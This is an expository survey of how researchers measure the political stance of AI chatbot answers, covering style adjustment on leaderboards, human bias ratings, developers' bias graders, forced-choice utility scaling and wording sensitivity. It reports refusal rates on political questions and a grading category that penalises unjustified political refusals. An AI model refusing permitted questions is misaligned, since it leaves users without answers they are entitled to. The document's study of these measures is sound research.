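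The question about which side the AI was on relates more directly to stance. Participants got it wrong in about 10 per cent of trials with hedged comments, 9 per cent with plain ones and 10 per cent with emphatic ones, and the researchers found no significant effect of tone. Hedging doesn't seem to hide which side a comment is on. But the question allowed only two answers, so people could have seen a hedged comment as much milder and still given the same answer.

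### Adding wording to the scaling model

Many collections of judgments already exist, and nobody can go back and randomise their wording. The usual remedy is to add measured features of the wording to the Bradley-Terry model. With one feature, such as length, the log-odds that text 1 beats text 2 become

S₁ − S₂ + γ(w₁ − w₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, w₁ and w₂ are the amounts of the feature in each text, and γ is the advantage that one more unit of it brings. The regression estimates γ together with the scale values. If the correction works, each scale value shows how the text would do against rivals with the same wording.

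The best-known use is on the website now called Arena, where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four features: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the group divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, because 20 extra words matter more to a 20-word answer than to a 500-word one, and then normalised the result.

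Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56 per cent of contests between otherwise equal chatbots. When the group left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The apparent effect of a feature therefore depends on which other features are in the model.

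Small coefficients were enough to rearrange the leaderboard:

| Chatbot | Rank before adjustment | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Arena extended the adjustment in 2025 to emojis and tone. A language model rated the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive, under instructions to ignore the subject. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Those users wanted that tone, so it is hard to call it mere wording.

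Both kinds of adjustment concern which answer people prefer. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed the site's votes and found that users strongly dislike tentative answers. This may be because tentative answers are less useful, so it doesn't show that users would judge them to take a weaker position.

Style adjustment has since become routine. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because such features are easy to add. It released the code as open source when it was still called LMArena. Its public data includes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment. According to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard would show unadjusted scores by default because style affects search differently from ordinary chat, which implies that adjusted scores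 were the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases, one of them towards the answer shown on the left. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

Three problems arise when a researcher applies this remedy to statements of opinion. First, the model cannot estimate γ if every statement has its own scale value. A chatbot on Arena gives answers of many lengths, so the regression can estimate whether it wins more often with longer ones. But a statement always has the same wording, so every value of γ fits the votes equally well, as with the invented statements A, B and C. The analyst has to either give all wordings of a position the same scale value, as in the crossed design, or scale chatbots instead of statements, using many answers from each.

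The second problem is that wording moves scores in opposite directions on the two sides of an issue. Suppose judges say which of two statements is more opposed to capital punishment, and vehemence shifts a statement's score by 0.8. An angry attack on executions gains 0.8, but an angry defence loses 0.8 because it sounds more strongly in favour. In a pool with equal numbers of attacks and defences, the estimated coefficient for vehemence will be close to zero, and the analyst may conclude that tone doesn't matter. The remedy is to count vehemence as positive for opponents and negative for supporters, which requires knowing each statement's side first. That is usually possible if readers can identify the side about nine times in ten, as in the experiment by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, though statements near the middle will be harder to classify.

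The third and most serious problem, which Liu and colleagues raised about length, is that the adjustment fails if wording and position are correlated. If each chatbot's vehement answers are, on average, 0.8 further along the scale than its calm ones, the regression will deduct about 0.8 for vehemence even if judges ignore tone completely. LMSYS acknowledged the same problem with length, since a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In a crossed design, the researcher decides which statements are vehement, so tone and position cannot be correlated by accident.

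### Does a hedge belong to the stance?

Randomisation cannot show whether the analyst should adjust for hedges at all. If a hedge expresses real doubt, removing its effect erases the difference between a person who is certain that executions should end and one who only leans that way. The rewriting prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead treats confidence as a matter of tone. The edit is meant to change how confident a response sounds, yet the prompt instructs the language model to preserve the response's meaning because "we are only adjusting the tone".

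The experiments above can't show which of these views is right, because the researchers chose where to put the hedges. In ordinary writing, a hedge is often a sign of the writer's doubt, so a judge who has learned to treat hedged claims as less firmly held is following a sensible rule, even when applying it to hedges that an experimenter added at random and that are unrelated to the writer's doubt. The experiments measure how much judges respond to hedges, but whether that response is too strong depends on what hedges mean in the texts being scaled.

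One reply is to report two values, one that includes the effect of hedges and one that removes it. Suppose a plain call to end executions for drug offences is at 0, a plain call to end executions for everything except murder is at 1.0, and a plain call to end all executions is at 1.2. If a hedge lowers a statement's value by 0.5, a hedged call to end all executions is at 0.7 with the hedge counted and 1.2 without it. It therefore ranks below the plain call with the murder exception if the hedge counts, and above it otherwise. Reporting both values shows how the ranking depends on that choice. The value that counts the hedge suits a study of how strongly a language model commits itself, and the value that removes it suits a study of how much the model's stated position would change the law.

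Adjusting for hedging works only if the analyst can tell a hedge from a limit on what the statement demands. The hedging instructions in *Jagged Judges* (2026) count opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and "caveats that qualify the position". Both "I may be wrong, but executions should end" and "Executions should end, except for treason" would therefore count as hedged, though only the second changes which executions would end. An analyst who adjusted for a single hedging score would remove part of the position, even in a study meant to measure only how far the demand goes.

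Another reply is to test whether a given model's hedges carry information. The collaboration experiment included a condition in which hedges appeared wherever a measure of the AI's uncertainty was high. The AI was wrong on 69 per cent of the hedged turns, so the hedges were informative but far from reliable. When correct turns were hedged by mistake, acceptance of them dropped from 87 to 49 per cent. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports no significant differences for this condition overall, but false alarms on that scale could outweigh the benefit of the useful warnings.

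Hedges about capital punishment cannot be checked against right answers in this way, but a researcher could ask a language model the same question many times and see whether it changes sides more often after hedged answers. If it changed sides 30 per cent of the time after a hedged answer and 5 per cent after a plain one, the hedges would reflect something like doubt. If it hedged nearly every answer and the rates were the same, the hedging would look like a habit, and removing its effect would lose little information.

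This test can also fail because doubt can stay the same from one answer to the next. A person who thinks abolition is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong may say so in the same words every time. A language model whose confidence was just as moderate and steady would never reverse itself, so the test would wrongly classify its hedges as habit. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model that changes sides may be reacting to small differences in the question.

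How much a model hedges also depends on its developer. Caoui found that answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time, while those from Anthropic's models stayed about as assertive as before. Users dislike tentative answers, so training a model on their preferences might reduce its hedging without changing its positions. Its views on capital punishment, for example, would then appear to have hardened on a scale that counts hedges.

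This dispute matters less when comparing one model's own answers. If the model puts "perhaps" in front of everything, both answers in every pair are hedged and the effects mostly cancel, as they did for the language model judges when both answers had a hedge. They don't cancel when a researcher compares the same answers with human statements or with a blunter model's answers. In those comparisons, a habitual hedge worth 0.5 would make every answer look milder by that amount.

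## Ratings of AI answers on contested questions

A chatbot's answer to a question about the death penalty combines a position with a choice of wording, and no experimenter has varied one while holding the other fixed. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of ratings of such answers from people and other language models. Most raters judged whether an answer was biased, fair or worthy of approval, not which of two answers took the stronger position.

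### How Americans rated the answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations, or 18 per person.

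Grimmer described the task in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Respondents chose the more biased of two answers, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of any bias. The "neither" option gives this method a zero point, which ordinary paired comparison lacks. But each rater decides what counts as zero and what counts as bias, which could be a position, a missing argument or a loaded word.

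The researchers scored each model by averaging the evaluations, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 got −0.17, and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got −0.02. If the researchers counted each verdict as −1, 0 or +1, verdicts of Democratic slant in o3's answers outnumbered verdicts of Republican slant by 17 percentage points. The average would then measure how many readers notice a slant, but it would be a poor measure of how far the answer goes. An answer that every reader finds slightly left-leaning would score −1, while one that half the readers find outrageously left-leaning and the rest find fair would score only −0.5.

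Republicans and Democrats saw a slant in the same direction. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of the slants that Republicans and Democrats saw must have been very small.

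This agreement is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than partisan dislike. If Democrats had called an answer biased whenever they disagreed with it, they would have rated these models as slanted to the right, or not slanted at all.

Raters differed on the size of the slant, and Republicans saw more of it. Hinckley found a similar difference between his groups of judges. A model's score therefore depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 60 per cent of Republicans and 30 per cent of Democrats call an answer left-slanted, and everyone else calls it neutral. If left-slanted counts as −1 and neutral as 0, the answer scores −0.45 on a panel with equal numbers of each party. The same answer scores about −0.53 if three quarters of the panel are Republicans.

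In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run that used the major models available by late summer 2025. This time xAI's Grok had the most left-leaning score, and only Gemini had no noticeable slant. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

### What the instruction to be neutral changed

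The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction significantly reduced perceived left-leaning bias, particularly among Republicans, and that users were more satisfied. Republicans had seen the most slant in the original answers, so their ratings had the most room to change.

The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides", as well as the phrase "careful consideration". An editor could add most of these to a one-sided answer without changing what it recommends. For example, "After careful consideration of a complex issue, the death penalty should be abolished" makes the same recommendation as "The death penalty should be abolished".

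The published examples suggest that position can change as well. One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model replied that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw this as left-leaning. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. Only the first answer recommends a policy, so the two differ in stance by any definition.

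However, the two answers also came from different companies, and Google's models had the least perceived slant even without the instruction, so the answers aren't a before-and-after pair. To find out how much the instruction did through wording alone, a researcher could take a model's ordinary answers, add only the cautious vocabulary, and have people rate those too. If people rated the edited answers nearly as neutral as the ones written under the instruction, the improvement would come mostly from wording.

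The cautious words are poor evidence of doubt, because a model that writes "complex" after being told to be neutral is following the instruction. Even where the expressed stance moved to the middle, the ratings can't show that the model would reach a different conclusion if asked for one.

### Answers written to take a side

A newer study included answers whose position the researchers had chosen. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, took 200 questions on 20 American controversies from posts on Reddit, some neutral and some angry. They collected ordinary answers from five models and had GPT-5.4 write three more for each question: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing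 which model had written it or how.

The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers computed the gaps from unrounded scores, except the gap for the liberal answer, which comes from the rounded figures.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
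| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |

The one-sided answers help show how large the gaps are. GPT's ordinary answers are about two fifths of the way from its balanced answers to its openly liberal ones, and Claude's are about a fifth of the way. These fractions are more informative than a score of −0.17 alone, though they assume that the gap in approval grows steadily with position.

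Taking the gap between the two sides' ratings also removes the effect of anything that pleases or annoys both equally, such as clear organisation, but not the effect of wording that only one side minds. If conservatives dislike the phrase "undocumented immigrants" and liberals don't notice it, an answer that uses the phrase will score as more liberal than the same answer without it.

Averages over issues can mislead too. Grok's gap is close to zero partly because its answers pleased liberals more on some issues, such as abortion, and conservatives more on others, such as deportation. A model that took a firm side on every issue could have an average gap of zero if its positions were evenly split between the parties.

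Participants rated each answer on seven statements, including whether they approved of it and whether it was fair. The ratings correlated strongly, and Stray and colleagues conclude that they all measured a single reaction, approval influenced by ideology. Someone asked whether an answer is biased may therefore be reporting largely whether they like it. Thurstone's five questions about nationalities were interchangeable in a similar way.

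The fairness ratings are the most worrying for anyone who wants to measure stance this way. On average, people rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as one that covered both. The slant was real, because the researchers had told GPT to write one-sided answers. Democrats in the earlier study did notice a slant towards their own party, so people can recognise one when asked directly about its direction.

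Readers can see a balanced answer as taking a position. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the one written for their side. The researchers attributed this to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant complained that on school vouchers "There are not two sides of this coin".

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic assess their models with automated graders, so they can repeat the tests on every new model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic asked in five ways, from liberal and emotional to conservative and emotional. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers for five kinds of bias. OpenAI doesn't sort these kinds into position and tone, so the last column is an interpretation.

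| Category | What the grader penalises | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Position |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one perspective or leaving others out | Position, shown by what the answer includes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance | Both |
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, for instance with scare quotes | Tone |
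| Political refusals | Declining to answer without a valid reason | Neither |

Even the first category depends partly on phrasing. A reader may take the same message from "Executions should end" and "Many people believe that executions should end," but only the first presents the opinion as the model's own. A model could therefore lower its score by attributing its opinions to other people.

The grader combines all five categories into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. The GPT-5 models improved in every category, so the change wasn't confined to tone. Bias was worst on emotional questions, and liberal ones produced more of it than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias, a figure that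 is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

This score measures how far an answer departs from OpenAI's standard, not which side it favours, so a polite case for abolishing the death penalty, an equally polite case for keeping it, and a balanced answer that mocks the user could all receive the same number. The 0.138 for o3 is therefore not comparable to its −0.17 from human raters, who judged which party its answers favoured.

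Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts instead of pairs of statements. The model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. The test has 1,350 of these pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether both requests got similarly deep, engaged and well-supported answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66.
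- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side through counterarguments, caveats or expressions of uncertainty. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of answers, and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent, a figure that Anthropic corrected from 28.
- Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4.

None of these measures identifies a model's own position. In most of the tasks the user chooses the position, and a model that writes equally forceful essays for and against the death penalty can get the top score for even-handedness. A habitual hedge appears in both essays, so its effect cancels out here too. The second measure mixes position with wording because it counts an "although" as well as a real counterargument.

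The choice of grader matters most where an answer is bland. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and Claude, the other grader, disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. It also passed some pairs in which one side's case was clearer and more persuasive. Claude graded both kinds of pair as failures. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether persuasive presentation should count.

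Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92 per cent of individual pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the models apply their standard consistently, but they could be consistently measuring the wrong thing. Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and that language models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. The second objection counts against the graders only if they are supposed to predict public reactions, since a grader that ignored an angry tone and judged position would also disagree with the public.

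### Models trained to withhold opinions

Developers also tell their models how to handle these questions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics the default. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn this off for uses such as debate practice. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully "without promoting any particular agenda".

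Besides writing rules, Anthropic has since early 2024 trained models with rewards for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to discuss topics such as abortion and gun control without taking sides, because "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Another is to try to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This comes close to training for a perceived slant of zero, so a rating near zero partly measures how well the training worked.

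A balanced answer about capital punishment will land near the middle of a scale from opposition to support. Indifference and ambivalence are already hard to tell apart there, and a withheld opinion will land in the same place. Suppose one model would choose abolition if pressed, another would choose to keep the death penalty, and a third has no consistent preference. If training leads all three to write the same two balanced paragraphs, they will get the same scale value however many judges compare them. The value correctly describes what they wrote, which is all that Thurstone claimed for a scale used on people who hide their views.

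Wording also has more influence when every answer is near the middle. Suppose two models give the same arguments for and against capital punishment, but one ends with the opponents' case. If ending that way moves an answer 0.3 towards opposition on the Bradley-Terry scale, judges will call that answer the more opposed of the two 57 per cent of the time. With enough judges, this would look like a reliable difference in stance, even though neither model took a side.

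### What perceived slant can establish

No published study seems to have had judges compare a language model's own statements on an issue in pairs for strength, then computed scale values from the results. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall came nearest. Their respondents compared AI answers in pairs, but they asked about bias and averaged the verdicts. Robinson and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to judgments of political position, but the arguments came from a television debate programme. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological*, measure models' ideological bias without human judges, using item response theory, a family of methods that infers a position from a pattern of answers.

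Ratings of perceived slant are still useful for some purposes. If the same people rate several models' answers to the same questions, the ratings show which model that public will find more partisan. A company that wants users of both parties to trust its chatbot needs to know this, whatever causes the perception. Ratings before and after a change, such as the instruction to be neutral, show whether the change reduced the slant readers perceive.

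These ratings can't show whether readers reacted to a recommendation, an omission or a word, because the answers differed in all three. A party label also isn't always a good guide to an answer's position. Stray and colleagues found that views on the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main division between liberals and conservatives in their data. A reader who calls an argument for abolishing the death penalty "left-leaning" is relying on a belief about what Democrats think. Readers wouldn't need that belief to rate how much an answer supports capital punishment.

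Readers may also see slant in a correct answer. Hall told Harrison that even the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as biased, and that he and his colleagues planned to test questions with clear factual answers. Conversely, raters looking for partisan slant could have judged a bad answer from Gemini to be neutral because it favoured neither party. When asked in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini replied that both were bad and that individuals should decide for themselves. Google soon fixed the problem.

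## What models choose, and whether it survives a change of question

A reader can't tell from two balanced paragraphs about the death penalty which policy a model would pick if forced to choose. Some researchers therefore make the model choose between options and no longer judge its text. The scaling mathematics stays much the same, but the numbers now describe the model's preferences. The wording of the researcher's question also becomes a concern, because it may change the model's answer.

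### Forced choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of events, including the gift of a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the descriptions in both orders.

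There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them. After a random first batch, a program fitted provisional values, then chose further pairs whose members had similar values and had appeared in few comparisons.

The probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is an outcome's average value to the model (its utility), σ is its spread, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. This is Thurstone's Case III. If x is one unit above y and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x 76 per cent of the time. If y's spread is 2, the figure falls to 67 per cent.

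Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable. The stronger models gave more one-sided answers, and those answers changed less when the options were reordered. Circular choices fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce 25 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted unseen choices more accurately. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

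As with human judges, a good fit doesn't show which standard the models apply. A consistent preference for cheerful wording would fit just as well. The wide range of outcomes also makes consistency easier, since a model can rank a kayak above an asteroid strike without having finely graded values.

A test with free-text answers is more persuasive. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and checked the replies against the utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the two ways of asking often agreed but gave different answers in a sizeable minority of cases.

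### A preference is not a measure of strength

The researchers also scaled 150 proposals for American policy. One was to abolish the federal death penalty and encourage the states to do the same. Its utility measures how much an AI model favours the proposal over the others, not how far the proposal goes. An AI model that would keep executions only for terrorism might give low utilities to both abolishing and extending the death penalty, as an unfolding model would predict.

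A low utility doesn't prove opposition either, because the scale has no natural zero. Thurstone described a remedy by a Mr. Horst, who asked people whether they would accept a particular disadvantage to gain a particular advantage. The share who would accept shows where neutrality lies between the two. For a policy, it is simpler to add "Federal law on the death penalty does not change" to the pool of outcomes. If the model ranks abolition above that outcome, it favours abolition over the present law.

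The wording of the descriptions may also affect the choice. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six languages, altered punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across these versions. But a high correlation over such varied outcomes can hide changes among policies that are close together, as it could among Hinckley's statements. The tests also left out loaded vocabulary. "End the killing of prisoners by the federal government" and "Spare federal murderers from execution" describe nearly the same policy, and a model could give them quite different utilities.

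### Scaling stereotypes

Wu, Li and Xue (2026) applied the same formula to social stereotypes in *SCoUT*. They gave models two of 98 social groups at a time, such as doctors and criminals, and asked which was higher in warmth or in competence. A well-known psychological theory says that stereotypes vary along these two dimensions.

Larger models again gave more predictable answers. The fitted values predicted 96 per cent of unseen warmth comparisons for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 69 per cent for DeepSeek-7B. When the prompt asked DeepSeek-7B to reason first, this rose to 84 per cent, so some of the apparent incoherence came from the prompt. With reasoning, the rankings from five models correlated at an average of 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence.

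Wu, Li and Xue also compared their scale with direct ratings, which gave more than a third of the groups exactly the same warmth score. The paired comparisons separated many of those groups. The wider spread of the scale's values, which the researchers also cite as an advantage, is not evidence of one because they had standardised those values to a fixed spread.

A model that calls one group warmer may be reporting a stereotype it has learned rather than applying one, and its choices alone don't show which. The researchers could also predict the group values from the activity of single attention heads, which are small components of the network, with correlations of up to 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. Adjusting those heads changed how models described people in short stories. The ranking therefore corresponds to internal activity that can affect a model's writing, though the experiment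 doesn't show how much it does so when nobody adjusts the heads.

### How a forced pair can create a stance

Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result is that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it again favoured some countries. When they added one, labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

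Forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large distance. Suppose a model with a neutral option would choose it 96 per cent of the time, the first country 3 per cent and the second 1 per cent. If removing the neutral option leaves the ratio between the two countries unchanged, the model picks the first country 75 per cent of the time, which is a distance of 1.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The model already favoured the first country, but most of the apparent strength of that preference comes from removing the neutral option.

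This does not prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues had already said that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and its training may have taught it that "No preference" is the proper reply. Khan and colleagues' result shows only that the ranking depends on forcing the model to make a choice it avoids when it can. A better test would give the model a task that could reveal the same preference without asking about it, such as dividing an aid budget.

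Models can also avoid taking a side even when the question has no neutral option. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. The researchers interpret the constant "A" as a way of expressing indifference. They support this by showing that the utilities predict other choices better when the two orders are averaged, which turns such pairs into ties.

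A simple bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it determines the answer only when the options are close. In that case, averaging would still improve the predictions, but some apparent ties would be mild preferences hidden by the bias. This matters for pairs such as two neighbouring positions on capital punishment.

### Neutral as an answerer, partisan as a judge

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, compared how often models stay neutral in different roles. Their No-Consensus Benchmark has about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models took on four roles:

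- Answering: the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- Judging pairs: the model read one argument for each side, both written by another copy of itself, and chose the better one or declared a tie.
- Rating singly: the model scored each argument from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- Debating: two copies argued for three rounds, and a third chose the winner or declared a tie.

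On the controversial questions, all five models were much less neutral in the other roles than when answering. The table gives the change in the share of neutral results, in percentage points.

| Model | Judging pairs | Rating singly | Debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −84 | −46 | −75 |
| GPT-4o | −79 | −61 | −58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −90 | −55 | −71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −96 | −66 | −35 |
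| Mistral 7B | −87 | −68 | −59 |

The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of question. On questions that required inferring what had happened in a short story, four of the five models were neutral more often when rating items one at a time than when answering.

Answering a question and judging arguments are different tasks, so the figures are not enough to support Radharapu and colleagues' conclusion that neutrality in ordinary answers may be a façade. Judges had instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so a judge could find one argument better written and still have no view on the issue. The researchers noticed that judges gave more weight to the quality of reasoning and presentation than to the side taken.

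GPT-4o also judged bare one-word answers, such as "Yes" and "No", instead of full arguments. It gave both sides very low scores and became extremely neutral. Perhaps it had no preference between the sides until it read full arguments for them, but the low scores could also have hidden a preference. Either way, a model's forced choice between two texts is poor evidence of which side it favors.

Neutrality in the answering role also depended partly on how the question was posed. In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often took a side. The researchers then offered neutrality in every role to give the models the best chance of choosing it.

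### Forced and open answers

Researchers had doubts about forced answers with older models too. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten of them the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers, none of them neutral. Most earlier studies had added an instruction to pick one of the four. Without it, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 contained arguments for both sides and 22 for one side.

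The researchers then forced the models to choose an answer and varied the question slightly, for instance by asking for a model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

They also asked the models to express an opinion in free text, such as a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. If the essays had revealed the models' real opinions, we would expect at least a few changes in the opposite direction. A better explanation is that the models have a general tendency to agree in multiple choice,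 or to disagree in essays.

The overall results were steadier than the individual answers. Both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten phrasings. But rephrasing the question moved GPT-3.5's economic score from −1.5 to −3.2, which makes it look about twice as left-wing.

### Positions in writing tasks

People ask chatbots to write something much more often than to fill in a questionnaire. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. In the experiments, they put each issue into 1,000 templates and drew five responses to each prompt from eight models. Another model classified each response as only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or a refusal.

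The categories partly separate direction from strength. A text that is "mostly" in favour also mentions something on the other side, as many hedged texts do. The classifier identified direction more accurately than strength. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77 with all the categories and 0.88 after the researchers merged "only" with "mostly".

Every model had a majority category on at least 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212, and on 111 of those that category was for or against rather than neutral. These results are much steadier than those from the questionnaires, though many texts on an issue can still differ from the majority.

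One issue was the ethics of the death penalty. When asked to write about it without being told to take a side, the largest model in each of the four families leaned clearly against it. The models' scores, the share of texts in favour minus the share against, were between −0.51 and −0.47. Democratic voters scored −0.04 on a comparable measure of support.

The score of −0.5 measures how often the models opposed the death penalty, not how strongly. A model could get this score by writing half its texts against the death penalty and half neutrally, or three quarters against and one quarter in favour. A text calling for an end to all executions counts the same as one that only lists more drawbacks than benefits.

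Telling the model which side to take could usually overcome such defaults, but some texts still included points from the other side. When the prompt framed an issue positively, GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote in favour on 167 of the 212 issues, and on 77 of those it typically mentioned drawbacks as well. A researcher who took these texts as evidence of the model's own position would largely be measuring the effect of the prompt.

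### Rewording, order and format in newer tests

Newer models change sides less often, but a question's vocabulary still affects their answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Its paired questions differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9 per cent of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 per cent for closed models.

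Answers to the two versions of a question differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, averaged over all the models and two answer formats. The closed models' answers moved in the same direction as the others' but rarely crossed to the opposite side of the scale, so most of their movement changed the strength of a position or went to or from neutral. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that the paired terms don't always mean exactly the same thing. Answers that reflect this difference aren't mistakes, but they make one model appear to hold two positions.

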